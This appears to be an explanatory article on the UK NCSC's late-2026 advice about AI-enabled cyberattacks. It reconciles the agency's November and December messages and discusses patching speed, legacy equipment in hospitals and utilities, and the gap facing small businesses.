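On 24 November the NCSC said that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice. The remedy for a forgotten key, for example, is the same whether a person or an AI finds it, but a company has much less time to correct its mistakes if an AI finds them.

A week later, after OpenAI's models had beaten the Zero Energy range, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Its priorities were to:

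- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)"
- replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside
- strengthen everything else, with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

The two messages are consistent because they cover different periods. The November advice concerns attacks that have already happened, many of which used cheap open models. The December advice concerns 2027, when the NCSC expects attackers to have open models about as capable as the ones that beat Zero Energy. It thinks such attacks would probably still be detectable, but detection helps only organisations that can respond in time. The claim about "nearly everything" also covers only the attacks the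 NCSC knows about, and it is least likely to know about the quietest ones.

Patching within hours would be a big change from a median of 43 days. It's plausible for a company with a few internet-facing systems and someone on call, which is why the NCSC wants companies to expose fewer systems first. A large organisation with hundreds of internet-facing systems will struggle to test that many updates in a day.

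Hospitals, factories and utilities often depend on equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. Their realistic options are to disconnect it from the internet or separate it from the rest of the network, as the utility in CISA's test had done with its control systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) partly blames past spending decisions for problems like this, saying that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

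Organisations that write software and have the staff to fix the flaws AI finds are best placed to benefit from it. The NCSC earlier forecast that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. A small business with no security staff can't keep pace by buying an AI tool that produces more alerts. It probably gains more from automatic updates and from paying another company to monitor its network, provided that company can take on new clients.
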